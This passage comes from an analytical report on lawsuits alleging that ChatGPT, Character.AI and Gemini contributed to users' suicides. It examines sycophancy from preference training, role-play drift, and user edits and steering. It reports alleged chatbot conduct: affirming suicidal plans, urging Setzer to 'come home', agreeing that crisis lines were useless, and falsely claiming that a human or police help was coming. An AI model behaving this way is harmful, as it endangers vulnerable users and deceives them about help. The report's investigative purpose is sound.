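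*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found the opposite in OLMo-3-7B, another open model. Its sycophancy emerged when its developers trained it on pairs of chosen and rejected replies. Training on the chosen replies alone produced less than half the increase, so the model seems to have learned from the contrast. The pairs contrasted the outputs of different models rather than replies that users had liked and disliked, so preference training can make a model sycophantic even if no user's approval is involved. Earlier studies also disagree about whether models are sycophantic before preference training, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*.

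None of these results establishes what happened in ChatGPT. OpenAI had feedback from a vast number of users, and how heavily it weighted that feedback could matter more than the general type of training.

Some harmful replies may come from the conversation itself, because a model that has begun to play a devoted friend will tend to continue the part. Roine and colleagues discuss an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him. It kept returning to love when he tried to change the subject, until he asked for help buying a rake and it went back to sounding like a search tool. Continuing a dramatic story explains these declarations more obviously than training to please the user does, because Roose was trying to stop them.

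Role-play and drift can't fully explain why chatbots respond differently to the same script, since the chatbots already diverge after the user first refuses help. Role-play and drift can also combine with approval training. If training makes a chatbot slightly more likely to affirm a hopeless thought, that affirmation becomes part of the text it continues for the next three hundred messages.

### Separating the explanations

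A developer could test these explanations by training three copies of the same starting model. The first would be trained without thumbs-up data, the second with it but otherwise identically, and the third to use a warmer style without any approval signal. The developer would then run all three through the same scripted conversations with a suicidal user, both short and long, and score replies that affirm the user's pain separately from replies that affirm a plan to die.

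If approval is the cause, the copy trained on thumbs-up data should affirm the plan more often than the first copy, and the gap should grow as approval is given more weight. If the warm copy affirms the plan just as often, a company could cause the problem without using any data from its users. If all three start well and get worse at the same rate, conversation length is the more likely cause. To test engagement separately, the developer would need another copy trained to predict whether users return, because people may come back to a chatbot whose replies they don't rate highly.

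OpenAI may already have much of what such a test needs. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its engineers made many versions of GPT-4o for the April update, each trained slightly differently, and tried a handful of them on users. If the company kept those versions, it could run them through its current suicide tests and compare the results with each version's reward weights and how often users came back. Outside researchers can't do this, because OpenAI never released GPT-4o's model weights and has since retired the model. The training records for the versions Raine used would show how heavily predicted user approval counted in training, and whether anyone had tested the effect of that weighting on conversations about suicide.

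## Sewell Setzer and the authorship of Character.AI's characters

Adam Raine talked to ChatGPT under its own name, with a personality OpenAI had chosen. Sewell Setzer spent months on Character.AI in a romantic role-play with a character named after Daenerys Targaryen, a queen in the television series *Game of Thrones*. Another user, a stranger to him, may have invented the character's personality and written her description. Setzer wrote his own side of the story and changed some of hers, and the company's model generated the rest.

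### Ten months on the app

Setzer downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, soon after he turned 14. *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025) published many of his chats for the first time. The chats show that he tried several characters at first. A teacher character turned a conversation about misbehaving in class toward sex. When he told a therapist character that nobody loved him, it offered soothing generalities.

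By the summer Setzer was talking almost daily to the Daenerys character, which he called Dany. Many of these conversations were sexual, and according to Barron, Setzer often began them that way. The chatbot went along with the relationship he imagined. Garcia told the Senate that an adult who sent a child the same messages would be in prison.

Setzer quit his school basketball team and began getting into trouble in class. His mother's original complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2024), says a therapist saw him five times in late 2023, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and recommended less social media. Neither the therapist nor his parents knew about Character.AI.

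Setzer talked about suicide to more than one character, and their replies differed. In September 2023, a counsellor character asked him not to harm himself and suggested that he talk to family or friends, or contact a hotline. He replied that the character didn't understand. His mother, Garcia, testified that the chatbot never told him that it was not human and that he needed a human's help. Her testimony is consistent with the published replies from Dany, but at least one other character did direct him to people.

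That winter he told Dany directly that he wanted to kill himself. Barron reports that the chatbot tried to dissuade him when he used explicit words. The complaint alleges a more dangerous exchange, in which the chatbot asked whether he had a plan and then said that his doubts about it were no reason not to go through with it. It also alleges that the chatbot kept bringing up suicide. Returning to the subject isn't harmful in itself. A trained helper would also ask about a plan, but would do so in order that someone could act on the answer, whereas the conversation Barron describes soon went back to sex.

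On 23 February 2024, after more trouble at school, Setzer's parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. He wrote in his journal that he could not stop thinking about Dany. Five days later he found the phone and opened the app. He promised to come home to Dany, and the chatbot asked him to come as soon as possible. He asked what it would say if he could come right then, and it told him to. He died by suicide that evening.

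The published exchange may be incomplete, because the messages the company withheld from Garcia include other statements from her son's last minutes. Her lawyers have reviewed these messages. If he plainly stated his intention in any of them, the chatbot's reply would be much harder to explain as a misunderstanding.

### What "coming home" could mean

The phrase is ordinary within the story, where a queen is waiting for an absent lover, he says he is on his way, and she tells him to hurry. Any model that continues fiction well might write that reply. But Setzer could not physically travel to a character on an app, so he could have meant opening the app again, imagining himself in her world, or dying.

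His journal suggests that he no longer distinguished between these meanings. He wrote about "shifting" to Dany's world. The term comes from an online pastime in which people try to imagine themselves into a fictional setting. Most people who do this are not trying to die, but his mother told CBS News that he thought he could enter that world by ending his life.

A copy of a New York Times report in the AI Incident Database says that Setzer knew the character, Dany, was not a real person, while the complaint says that he lacked the maturity to understand this. Both accounts could be partly right, since people can know that something is software and still long for it.

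His earlier messages contained clues to what he meant. Judge Anne Conway's order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) quotes one in which he promised Dany that he would "keep living" and try to get back to her. In that message, he linked returning to her with staying alive. But he also called the world he was in cruel and himself meaningless in it, so returning to her already meant leaving that world. In late 2023 he apologised for taking so long to come home and said everything would be all right once they were together. The chatbot urged him to come quickly. Barron found that it discouraged him when he named suicide but encouraged him when he spoke of coming to her.

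A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this history matters. Suppose that on a given night 1% of users in romantic role-plays write such a phrase innocently, while 20% of users who are about to attempt suicide write it. The phrase then multiplies the odds of an attempt by 20. If a user with no other warning signs starts with a risk of one in 100,000, the phrase raises it to about one in 5,000. If a user who has recently said he wants to die starts at one in 500, the phrase raises his risk to about one in 26. A company can't treat every such message as an emergency, but its chatbot can easily leave the story and ask the second user what he means.

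After months of conversation, the winter messages may no longer have fit in the model's input. Garcia recovered at least some of the old chats from her son's account after his death, so the company still had them. It could have used a classifier to detect Setzer's statements about suicide and added a short note about them to the model's input, even if the original messages no longer fit.

### How users make and change a character

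A user who creates a character types a name, a tagline, a description of up to 500 characters and a greeting. The user can add a longer "definition", which most often contains sample dialogue, and choose whether other people may use the character. Only the greeting appears exactly as the creator wrote it, with the creator's username beside it, and the model generates every reply after that.

The person chatting can influence the character too. They can write a persona that describes who they are in the story, and Setzer used several with names that suited the series. They can also rate a reply, ask for a different one or rewrite it. Asking for more replies raises the chance of getting the kind the user wants. If 5% of the possible replies to a message are romantic, a user who generates ten has about a 40% chance of getting at least one romantic reply, and the model then continues from whichever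 reply the user keeps. If the user rewrites a reply, the model continues from the new text as if the character had said it.

Characters don't always follow their creator's instructions. In June 2024, Garcia's side created three characters to test this. One, defined as someone who would never kiss anyone, kissed the test user after a few exchanges. Another, described as someone who would never tell a story, told one on request. A third, instructed never to swear, listed swear words when the user asked for them. In a new chat, it was reluctant at first but still gave some.

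The family concludes in its complaint that these tests show the company, not the creator, controls the characters. But in two of the three tests, the user had asked for exactly what the creator had ruled out. Those two results show the user overruling the creator, which supports the company's argument about users as well as the family's argument about the model. The family's side also chose which results to publish from about two hours of testing.

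### The replies Setzer rewrote

Jerry Ruoti, Character.AI's head of trust and safety, cited a company investigation when he said that Setzer had written the most graphic replies. He told CBS News that the investigation had confirmed that Setzer rewrote the chatbot's replies "in a number of instances".

The complaint partly supports this. It acknowledges that the word "edited" appears under some of the replies in Setzer's chats, and Michigan Public (2024) reports that the app labels rewritten replies this way. But Garcia could not see the originals, so she could not tell whether her son had made them more or less explicit. The company should be able to compare the two versions, but it gave CBS News only its conclusion. There is therefore strong evidence that he edited replies, but the only evidence of what he changed is the company's statement.

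Even if Ruoti is right, the model could produce sexual replies without edits. In August 2024, a tester for the family opened an account as a 13-year-old and chatted with characters the app recommended. In one conversation, the tester typed 80 words and the model generated 4,135, much of it sexual. The tester played along with the scene, so the word counts don't show who started it.

Setzer's edits could also have affected later replies that he didn't touch, so the company's point is stronger for the sexual role-play than a count of edited replies would suggest. This possible influence does much less to explain the replies about coming home. The complaint says that, as far as Garcia knows, nobody edited the messages it reproduces except those labeled as edited. Character.AI later announced that minors would no longer be able to edit replies. *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop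 chatting up teens* describes editing as a way to add content that the company might otherwise block.

### Dividing the authorship

If another user created Dany, that person chose a name that would have been in the model's training data and perhaps gave her a romantic temperament. The creator could foresee that people would flirt with her, but little about Setzer, because Character.AI shows creators how many people have talked to a character and not what they said. The creator had no way to learn that a 14-year-old was telling Dany he wanted to die, or to correct her replies.

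People who create characters can still do harm knowingly. Fortune (2025) reported that Garcia's lawyers had found characters on the app that were made with her son's picture and meant to imitate his personality, including one with his voice. The lawyers said the company agreed that the characters broke its terms and was working to remove them.

Setzer chose his personas, wrote his messages and introduced the idea of coming home. He steered many conversations toward romance, and he could expect a romantic message to get a romantic reply. It was much harder for him to foresee what months of such replies would do to him. He was 14, in poor mental health, and using an app that Apple's store listed as suitable for ages 12 and over.

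The model generated most of Dany's words. It can't foresee consequences as a person can, but it responded differently to a plain statement about suicide than to a promise to come to her. In another test described in the complaint, a user registered as a 13-year-old talked about leaving their own reality to join a character. The chatbot objected that this was too dangerous, then invited the user to come anyway. This was only one conversation, and the tester may have had Setzer's messages in mind, but it suggests why alarm in a reply is a weak safeguard during role-play. A lover's fear makes the scene more dramatic, so the model can express it and continue the story.

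The company trained the model, offered the editing tool to a 14-year-old and decided what its filter would do. During the August 2024 test, the filter blocked replies eight times for breaking the company's guidelines, but the role-play continued after each interruption because the company had set the software to allow it.

Some of the company's staff had also worked on this problem before. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built a chatbot called Meena at Google. Former Google employees told Barron that the team could easily get Meena to respond properly when someone spoke openly about suicide, but struggled with indirect language. Meena's head of safety wrote a memo on how it should handle suicidal users, and he later followed the founders to Character.AI. These anonymous accounts concern an earlier model and don't show what Character.AI tested. But in Setzer's conversations,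 the chatbot likewise discouraged explicit talk of suicide and missed indirect references to it, which makes it difficult to argue that nobody could have foreseen this.

The public evidence suggests that Setzer contributed most to the sexual role-play, and that Character.AI had the most control over whether the story continued after he talked about suicide. Only the company could both read his conversations and change how the model responded to them.

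### Whether the model was only playing a part

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argue in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character, with no single self behind the part. They compare it to a player of twenty questions who has not settled on an object and only keeps each answer consistent with earlier ones. If the user regenerates the last answer, the object may change.

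On this view, Dany did not want Setzer to live or die. The model wrote what a lonely queen might say to an absent lover, or a plea for his life when his words made that the likelier next line. This explains how the same character could try to dissuade him in one exchange and urge him to come to her in another, without any plan to harm him. It also means that the people who supplied the part, including Setzer, helped shape what the character said. But Shanahan and colleagues don't treat role-play as harmless, because a chatbot that acts out a threat can do as much damage as one that means it.

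The main objection to using this as a defence is that a model's training determines which parts it will play and when it will stop. Developers already train models to refuse some roles and to leave a story when a user seems to be in danger, much as an actor would stop a scene if their partner seemed to be in real trouble. The counsellor character's reply shows that Character.AI's software could suggest a hotline in at least one role.

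Training a model to recognise real danger inside fiction is difficult. In one exchange Barron describes, Setzer mixed his hatred of himself with details from the series' medieval world, and software screening for realistic threats might have dismissed it. A model that stopped every tragic love story would frustrate many people who are only writing fiction. It could instead pause the story for one message, ask whether the person rather than the character wanted to die, and resume only if the answer was reassuring.

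### Changing the character and the model separately

Researchers could separate a character's influence from the model's by testing several character descriptions on each of several models. The same scripted user would talk to every combination, mentioning suicide openly in some conversations and only hinting at it in others. If the Dany description produced encouragement on every model, her creator's choices would matter a great deal. If one model encouraged the user whatever character it played, the cause would more likely be its training. Both could also contribute. For example, a possessive lover could be dangerous only on a model that rarely breaks character.

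Some studies have done part of this by changing the character while keeping the model fixed. Liao and colleagues tested three Character.AI characters that ran on one model, and replies from all three were flagged as harmful at similarly high rates. Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues found a much larger effect in *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), where some personas made the model's output up to six times as toxic. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Deshpande and colleagues measured rude and offensive text rather than replies to suicidal users, and the Character.AI rates were already so high that a worse character could hardly have raised them.

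Neither study gave the same character to different models. Tests of Character.AI today may also reveal little about the model Setzer used. According to the complaint, the company moved away from building its own models in 2024 and began using open-source models from other developers.

If the company kept the old model, it could run a more direct test. It could give the model Setzer's conversation up to the final exchange, generate a thousand replies and count how many encouraged him. It could then restore the original wording of the replies he had edited and repeat the test. If the results barely changed, his edits would have had little effect on the final reply. The company could also replace Dany's description with a neutral one to estimate how much the character's creator had contributed. These tests would help settle part of the dispute over authorship, but they could not show what would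 have happened if the whole relationship had developed differently.

### Juliana Peralta

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023 after confiding in Hero, a Character.AI character from a video game. Her parents sued in September 2025, alleging that she repeatedly told the character she was suicidal, and that it offered encouragement and kept her talking but did not direct her to crisis help.

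Many of the most troubling replies to Setzer came after he used indirect language in a romantic story. Peralta's parents say her character played a supportive friend and stayed in that role even after she had spoken directly. If they are right, the problem did not depend on the Daenerys description, a romantic story or a misunderstood phrase. However, according to news reports, both teenagers had written about "shifting" in their journals, so they may have shared other online influences.

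### The order and the settlement

In May 2025, Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, including those for design defects, negligence and failure to warn. She held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from its design rather than from the ideas or expressions in it. Her examples of alleged design faults included the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms. This approach made it less important who wrote each message, because a failure to check ages does not depend on who wrote the character's lines. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* quotes a similar argument from Garcia's lawyers, who had said the issue was the design of a chatbot that the defendants knew, or should have known, would behave this way.

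Conway also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. Garcia would still have had to prove at trial that the design was defective and caused her son's death.

Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for such a claim, and Setzer's interactions were all on electronic devices. Even if the conduct had been outrageous enough, the defendants had directed it at Setzer rather than his mother, and she had not been present.

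The claims against Google also survived, partly because Garcia alleged that Google had supplied technology for the app and knew of the dangers. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points out that the judge could not yet consider evidence of any safety changes made after Google's early warnings. Such evidence might have changed the result later.

The company's broadest defence was that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Barron explains that this argument didn't require the company to identify a speaker, because American law also protects people's right to receive speech. Courts had rejected earlier suits that blamed suicides or killings on a song, a fantasy game and a video game. If chatbot output had the same protection, most suits like Garcia's would fail too.

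Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining why words assembled by a language model express anything. Conway left the question open for a later stage, so Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, overstates the ruling when it describes it as a rejection of the company's argument. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls her analysis "cursory".

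The court had scheduled a trial for November 2026. In January 2026, Garcia and the defendants (Character.AI's maker, its founders and Google) told the court they had agreed to settle. The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms. No court decided whether the app was defective or caused Setzer's death, and the company never had to show a jury the original versions of the replies he rewrote.

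## Other deaths and what a set of lawsuits can show

If steering explains the harmful replies in these lawsuits, the users should have had to push the chatbot to get them. Adam Raine had to only some of the time. Other cases could show whether people who behaved differently received similar replies. By December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and another family had sued Google. But most of what the public knows about these cases comes from the plaintiffs' lawyers.

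### Seven more cases

The table compares seven people who died. All of them used ChatGPT except Jonathan Gavalas, who used Google's Gemini. The columns after age contain only allegations, and "not specified" means that the lawyers' published summary doesn't include that detail.

| Person | Age | Who first mentioned suicide | Role the chatbot took | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Not specified | Close friend | Encouraged him for hours and falsely claimed to be bringing in a person |
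| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Not specified | Companion | Gave information about a method |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 | Not specified | Not specified | Told him that describing his plans would bring help |
| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | No conversation about suicide described | Not specified | Fed his delusions |
| Jonathan Gavalas | 36 | Not specified | Not specified | Fed his delusions |
| Alice Carrier | 24 | She did | Friend and therapist | Agreed that crisis lines were unhelpful |
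| Mathias Habib | 15 | He did | Philosophy mentor | Introduced bleak ideas before he mentioned suicide |

None of these accounts mentions a false reason for asking, such as Raine's claim that he was writing fiction. The omission is weak evidence that nobody gave one, because a plaintiff's lawyer would have little reason to include it in a summary. Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc.*, for example, alleges that ChatGPT explained a method after weeks of growing dependence, but doesn't say what Lacey had asked or whether ChatGPT had refused him before. His case can't be evidence for or against the steering account until his messages with ChatGPT are public.

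OpenAI has responded publicly in general terms. After the Shamblin suit, it expressed sympathy and pointed to ChatGPT's training in recognising distress, according to IBTimes UK's *Parents Sue ChatGPT After Son's Suicide*. It called Carrier's death heartbreaking and said the version she used was no longer available. Withdrawing a model protects later users but doesn't settle who was responsible for its replies.

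### Who moved the conversations toward suicide

Alice Carrier, a web developer in Montreal, began using ChatGPT in 2023 to fix computer problems. The next year she started asking it what to do about her suicidal thoughts, and about methods. Her mother, Kristie Carrier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that Alice disclosed suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times and that ChatGPT criticised crisis lines, according to the Reuters report *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (The Straits Times, 2026).

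Alice plays a larger part in the report's fuller account of the complaint. ChatGPT recommended a crisis line at first, and again after she told it about a suicide attempt. She replied that crisis lines didn't help, and it agreed with her, much as it had confirmed Raine's belief that his brother did not really know him.

This is steering in a weak sense. Carrier turned down one kind of help, as many people in a crisis do. A trained helper would have asked what had gone wrong with the crisis line and suggested somebody else, but the newer chatbots in Nepal and colleagues' audit seldom asked such a question. If her mother's account is right, this common chatbot weakness and a common reaction to a crisis seem enough to explain Carrier's experience, without assuming that she was unusually determined.

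The complaint about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, attributes much more of the initiative to the chatbot. Bernard and Hendrix list it among the suits of 14 October 2026. In a press release from Tech Justice Law (2026), his lawyers allege that ChatGPT led him "unprompted" into conversations that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom. They also say that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death.

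"Unprompted" needs some qualification. According to The San Francisco Focal's account of the suit, Mathias raised the subject of Stoicism himself by mentioning a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. The conversations changed after that, and the chatbot allegedly dwelt on the darkest side of Stoicism. In late March 2026 he expressed suicidal thoughts and asked whether he should kill himself. The suit alleges that ChatGPT romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers and, in April, helped him arrange posts to appear after his death.

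His father also notes that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. Eudaimonia is a Greek philosophical term for living well, so the count shows how much of the conversation was about philosophy but not how bleak it was. The order of the messages would be better evidence. If ChatGPT described life as suffering before Mathias expressed any unhappiness, the idea came from the chatbot. If he had already hinted at despair, the case would look more like Carrier's.

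Researchers could test this allegation fairly easily. They could start many conversations with the same model by saying that the user is 15 and reading about Marcus Aurelius, continue with neutral questions, and count how often the model brought up the worthlessness of life. A high count would support the family's allegation without relying on evidence about Mathias. A low count would suggest that his other messages mattered, or that he was unlucky.

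OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so a later model probably produced the replies in these March and April conversations. If the allegations are accurate, replacing GPT-4o did not remove the problem.

### Promises of human help

Two of the suits allege the same unusual failure. Joshua Enneking asked ChatGPT what kinds of messages would lead to human review, according to Daily Citizen's *Florida Sues OpenAI for Causing Consumers to Harm Themselves, Others*, an article on an advocacy group's news site. His mother's lawyers allege in Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc.* that the chatbot told him a detailed account of an imminent plan would bring in the police. They say that he spent hours giving it those details on the day he died, and that nobody came.

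In his later messages, Enneking allegedly did exactly what he had been told would bring help, which makes it less likely that he had asked what triggers a review in order to avoid one. His lawyers call these messages a cry for help. If they have described them correctly, he was steering the conversation toward rescue, as Raine was when he hoped that someone would find a sign of his plan.

The lawyers go further and claim that OpenAI had no human review system, which seems too broad. Edelson PC (2026), the firm that represents the Raines, alleges in other suits that an OpenAI safety team reviewed a user's account in June 2025 over threats of violence. But OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. So OpenAI could have had human reviewers and still had no way to do what ChatGPT had promised Enneking.

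Zane Shamblin's parents allege something similar. He first used ChatGPT for homework, and Tuquero reports that he and the chatbot later told each other "I love you". *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a guide to the complaint by the law firm McGuireWoods, describes a message telling him that he was being handed over to a human, although the chatbot continued the conversation. Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc.* also alleges that the chatbot repeatedly asked during his last conversation whether it was time.

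CNN journalists read more than 70 pages of Shamblin's messages, so his case depends less on his lawyers' summary than most of the others do. NBC Palm Springs' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Encouraged Their Son's Suicide* (2025) reports that the journalists found ChatGPT offered a crisis line number only after four and a half hours. It also reports that, according to his parents, he had struggled with depression and isolation. According to McGuireWoods' summary, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT caused the isolation that led to his depression. Messages and medical records from before he became attached to the chatbot could help show whether he was already isolated and depressed.

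A false promise of human help is hard to blame on the user in either case. A language model can write that a person is on the way, whether or not such a service exists, because the sentence fits the conversation. OpenAI could check its records to see how often ChatGPT made this promise and whether anything happened afterwards. If ChatGPT made the promise to many users who had never tried to get around a safeguard, the fault would clearly lie with the product.

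### Cases that began with delusions

In Tech Justice Law's *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc.*, lawyers for Joe Ceccanti's widow say that he used ChatGPT without trouble until GPT-4o arrived, then came to believe that he had broken mathematics and physics. They say that his messages and the replies both descended into symbols and gibberish. That sounds like mutual escalation, although it is unclear from their account who first suggested that he had made a great discovery. His widow does not allege that he pressed ChatGPT about suicide.

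The user-provocation defence is weak here because Ceccanti isn't said to have sought any harmful reply. Causation is a bigger difficulty for his widow. He had a breakdown when he tried to stop using ChatGPT and was hospitalised against his will. After a second crisis, a behavioural health centre took him in but released him hours later, and he then died by suicide. OpenAI could argue that his illness or his medical care explained his death better than chats he had tried to give up.

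Edelson PC also represents Gavalas's father, who is suing Google. The firm makes a still more extreme allegation there, that Gemini created an "immersive delusional world" and led Gavalas to attempt a mass-casualty attack before he died in October 2025. This is the plaintiff's account, and it doesn't establish whether Gavalas or Gemini began the story. If a court accepted it, though, explanations based only on OpenAI's training or on GPT-4o would be incomplete.

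Two further suits show how much the evidence from the user's side might differ. Austin Gray, a man in his early forties who was in therapy, shared affectionate nicknames with ChatGPT. His mother alleges that he told it he did not want to die, Courthouse News reports. Michael Lines survived a suicide attempt and alleges in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) that ChatGPT encouraged him that day. He can explain what he meant by his messages, and OpenAI's lawyers can question him about them. His memory may be imperfect and he has a stake in the result, but in the other cases everyone has to guess what the user meant.

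### How a death becomes a lawsuit

Edelson PC advertises free case reviews and works on contingency, so it is paid only if the client wins. A firm paid this way will prefer a transcript with shocking replies to one in which the chatbot recommended a crisis line every night and the person died anyway. Families of people whom a chatbot helped have no reason to call a lawyer.

Some cases may also never lead to a lawsuit. A family may never unlock the phone, or may not know that the person used a chatbot. The Habibs had no information for three months while Lebanese police examined Mathias's devices. Other families live where no lawyer takes such cases, or would rather not read the messages. The number of deaths that chatbots contributed to could therefore be higher or lower than the number of suits.

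The suits are also not independent of one another. Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center brought seven of the first eight in the California proceeding. In the petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), they said they were investigating dozens more possible claimants. Tech Justice Law's web pages on Shamblin, Lacey, Enneking and Ceccanti share an almost identical sentence about GPT-4o's design and an update about "Hannah's case", which belongs to another client. The similar wording comes partly from a template and can't corroborate the allegations.

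The petition has the same weakness. The lawyers blame all five deaths, including Raine's, on harms "such as AI-related delusional disorder", although nothing in his published messages suggests that he was delusional. They give Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another. They also had a reason to stress what the cases shared, because they were trying to persuade a judge that the cases belonged together. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, calls the petition "a partisan presentation" but potentially helpful.

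All eight suits in the petition blame GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model for more than a year, until August 2025. Most ChatGPT users who died that summer would therefore have been using it even if it had no effect on them. To show that it was more dangerous than other models, researchers would need to compare how often users of each model came to harm.

Even a biased sample of lawsuits could disprove the claim that ChatGPT gives harmful replies only to people who deceive it. One complete transcript in which a user got such replies without deceiving it would be enough, and Enneking's and Habib's cases might supply one. But no number of lawsuits can show how often such conversations happen or how many of the people who died would otherwise have lived.

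### How many users would die anyway

ChatGPT has so many users that some will die by suicide soon after using it, whatever it writes to them. The plaintiffs' petition puts the number of weekly users in the United States at 67.7 million in August 2025. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted about 49,300 suicides in the country in 2023, or 14.1 per 100,000 people after adjusting for age. If ChatGPT's users died at that rate, and ChatGPT had no effect on any of them, about 9,500 would die by suicide in a year:

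67,700,000 × 14.1 / 100,000 ≈ 9,546

That is more than 180 a week. The true figure could be higher or lower, because ChatGPT users differ from the population in age, health and other ways, and the number of users has probably changed since. But the estimate would have to be hundreds of times too high for 33 lawsuits to be a large number by comparison.

Most of those 9,500 people would never have mentioned suicide to a chatbot. Suppose that one in 20 had, and that ChatGPT had replied badly to one in 20 of those. There would then be about 24 new transcripts a year that seemed to support a strong lawsuit. Both fractions are invented, so the example shows only that disturbing transcripts could keep appearing even if ChatGPT had no effect on the number of deaths.

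The same arithmetic does not rule out harm from ChatGPT. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, about 95 more Americans would die each year. Nobody would notice this in the national count of suicides, which rose by about 2,200 between 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A 1% decrease would save about 95 people a year, and their families would not know that ChatGPT had helped.

Base rates are also irrelevant to whether a particular reply was dangerous. A chatbot that gives a suicidal teenager information about a method has failed, even if he would have died without it. Base rates do undermine the inference that a bad reply caused a death because the death came later. Showing causation requires evidence from the case itself, for example that the person planned to tell a parent but dropped the plan after the chatbot advised against it.

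### How many users talk about suicide

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, a figure Tuquero also reports. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this would be roughly 1.2 million people a week. Applying the same percentage to the petition's figure for American users gives about 100,000 people.

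Small measurement errors can greatly distort an estimate of something this rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand would add 800,000 people to the total. It could also miss many users who only hint at their plans. OpenAI cautioned that these conversations are hard to detect and measure. The estimate is more than a year old, and the company has since changed its models.

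We also can't tell from a weekly figure how many people are involved over a year. The yearly share could be anywhere from about 0.15%, if the same users came back every week, to 7.8%, if the users were different every week. In a 2023 government survey, about 1.4% of American adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year, which is within that range. OpenAI's estimate is therefore not evidence that ChatGPT users are more or less suicidal than other people.

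It does show how large the responsibility is. If ChatGPT replied dangerously to only 1% of those 1.2 million people, 12,000 people would receive a dangerous reply each week. Sound replies to the other 99% could also reach far more people than most crisis services do.

### Evidence that chatbots help

Some users believe that a chatbot saved their lives. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Thirty of them, about 3%, wrote, without being asked, that the app had stopped them from attempting suicide.

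These reports deserve to be taken seriously because the students had no obvious reason to make them up. But every respondent had used Replika for at least a month, so the survey missed people who had disliked it or felt worse and left, as well as any who had died. It also had no comparison group, and people can't be certain what they would have done without the app, especially since severe suicidal desire often passes within hours. Replika has changed since the survey, and it did badly with simulated suicidal users in later tests by Liao and colleagues. Replika could have comforted some students and endangered others.

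A randomised trial gives stronger evidence of benefit, though for a different kind of product. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues gave about half of 210 adults access to Therabot, a chatbot trained on dialogues written by mental health experts, and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by about half among Therabot users with depression, more than in the waiting-list group.

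The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, and any regular attention might have done better than that, so it doesn't show how Therabot compares with a human therapist or a weekly phone call. The researchers also excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, and staff monitored the conversations, stepping in 15 times over participants' safety and 13 times to correct something Therabot had written. The results are a reason to think that a carefully built and supervised chatbot can relieve depression, but they are little evidence of how an unsupervised one would affect a suicidal person.

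### Measuring an effect on suicide

Neither the survey nor the trial estimates how chatbots affect the number of suicides, and the lawsuits and OpenAI's figures can't show this either. An ordinary trial would be far too small to measure the effect. At the national rate, researchers would expect about 0.002 suicides among 210 people in four weeks. To have a good chance of detecting a 10% change in that rate in the general population, they would need to follow roughly 12 million people in each group for a year.

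Studying people already at high risk would reduce that number. Researchers could also count attempts, which are far more common than deaths. Or they could adapt the interviews that compared the day before a teenager's attempt with an earlier day, and add chat logs. But people may turn to a chatbot because they are getting worse, so researchers couldn't tell from a rise in use alone whether the chatbot was causing the crisis or the person was looking for help with it.

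The companies could get around this problem because chatbots' replies are partly random. A company could take users who had sent nearly identical messages and compare what they wrote over the following days, depending on whether the chatbot had referred them to a crisis line. Chance rather than the user's condition would have determined who got a referral, so a consistent difference would be evidence that referrals have an effect. But the company would see only the people who kept writing. Someone who stopped might have recovered, switched to another chatbot or died, and the company could not tell which without health or death records that users have not agreed to share.

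## What the rules told the user and what they told the model

OpenAI's terms of use and usage policies set out what people may do with ChatGPT, and a separate set of OpenAI instructions describes how the model should reply. OpenAI's lawyers cite the terms and policies when they argue that Adam Raine broke the rules, while his family's lawyers rely mostly on the instructions for the model.

### The rules for users

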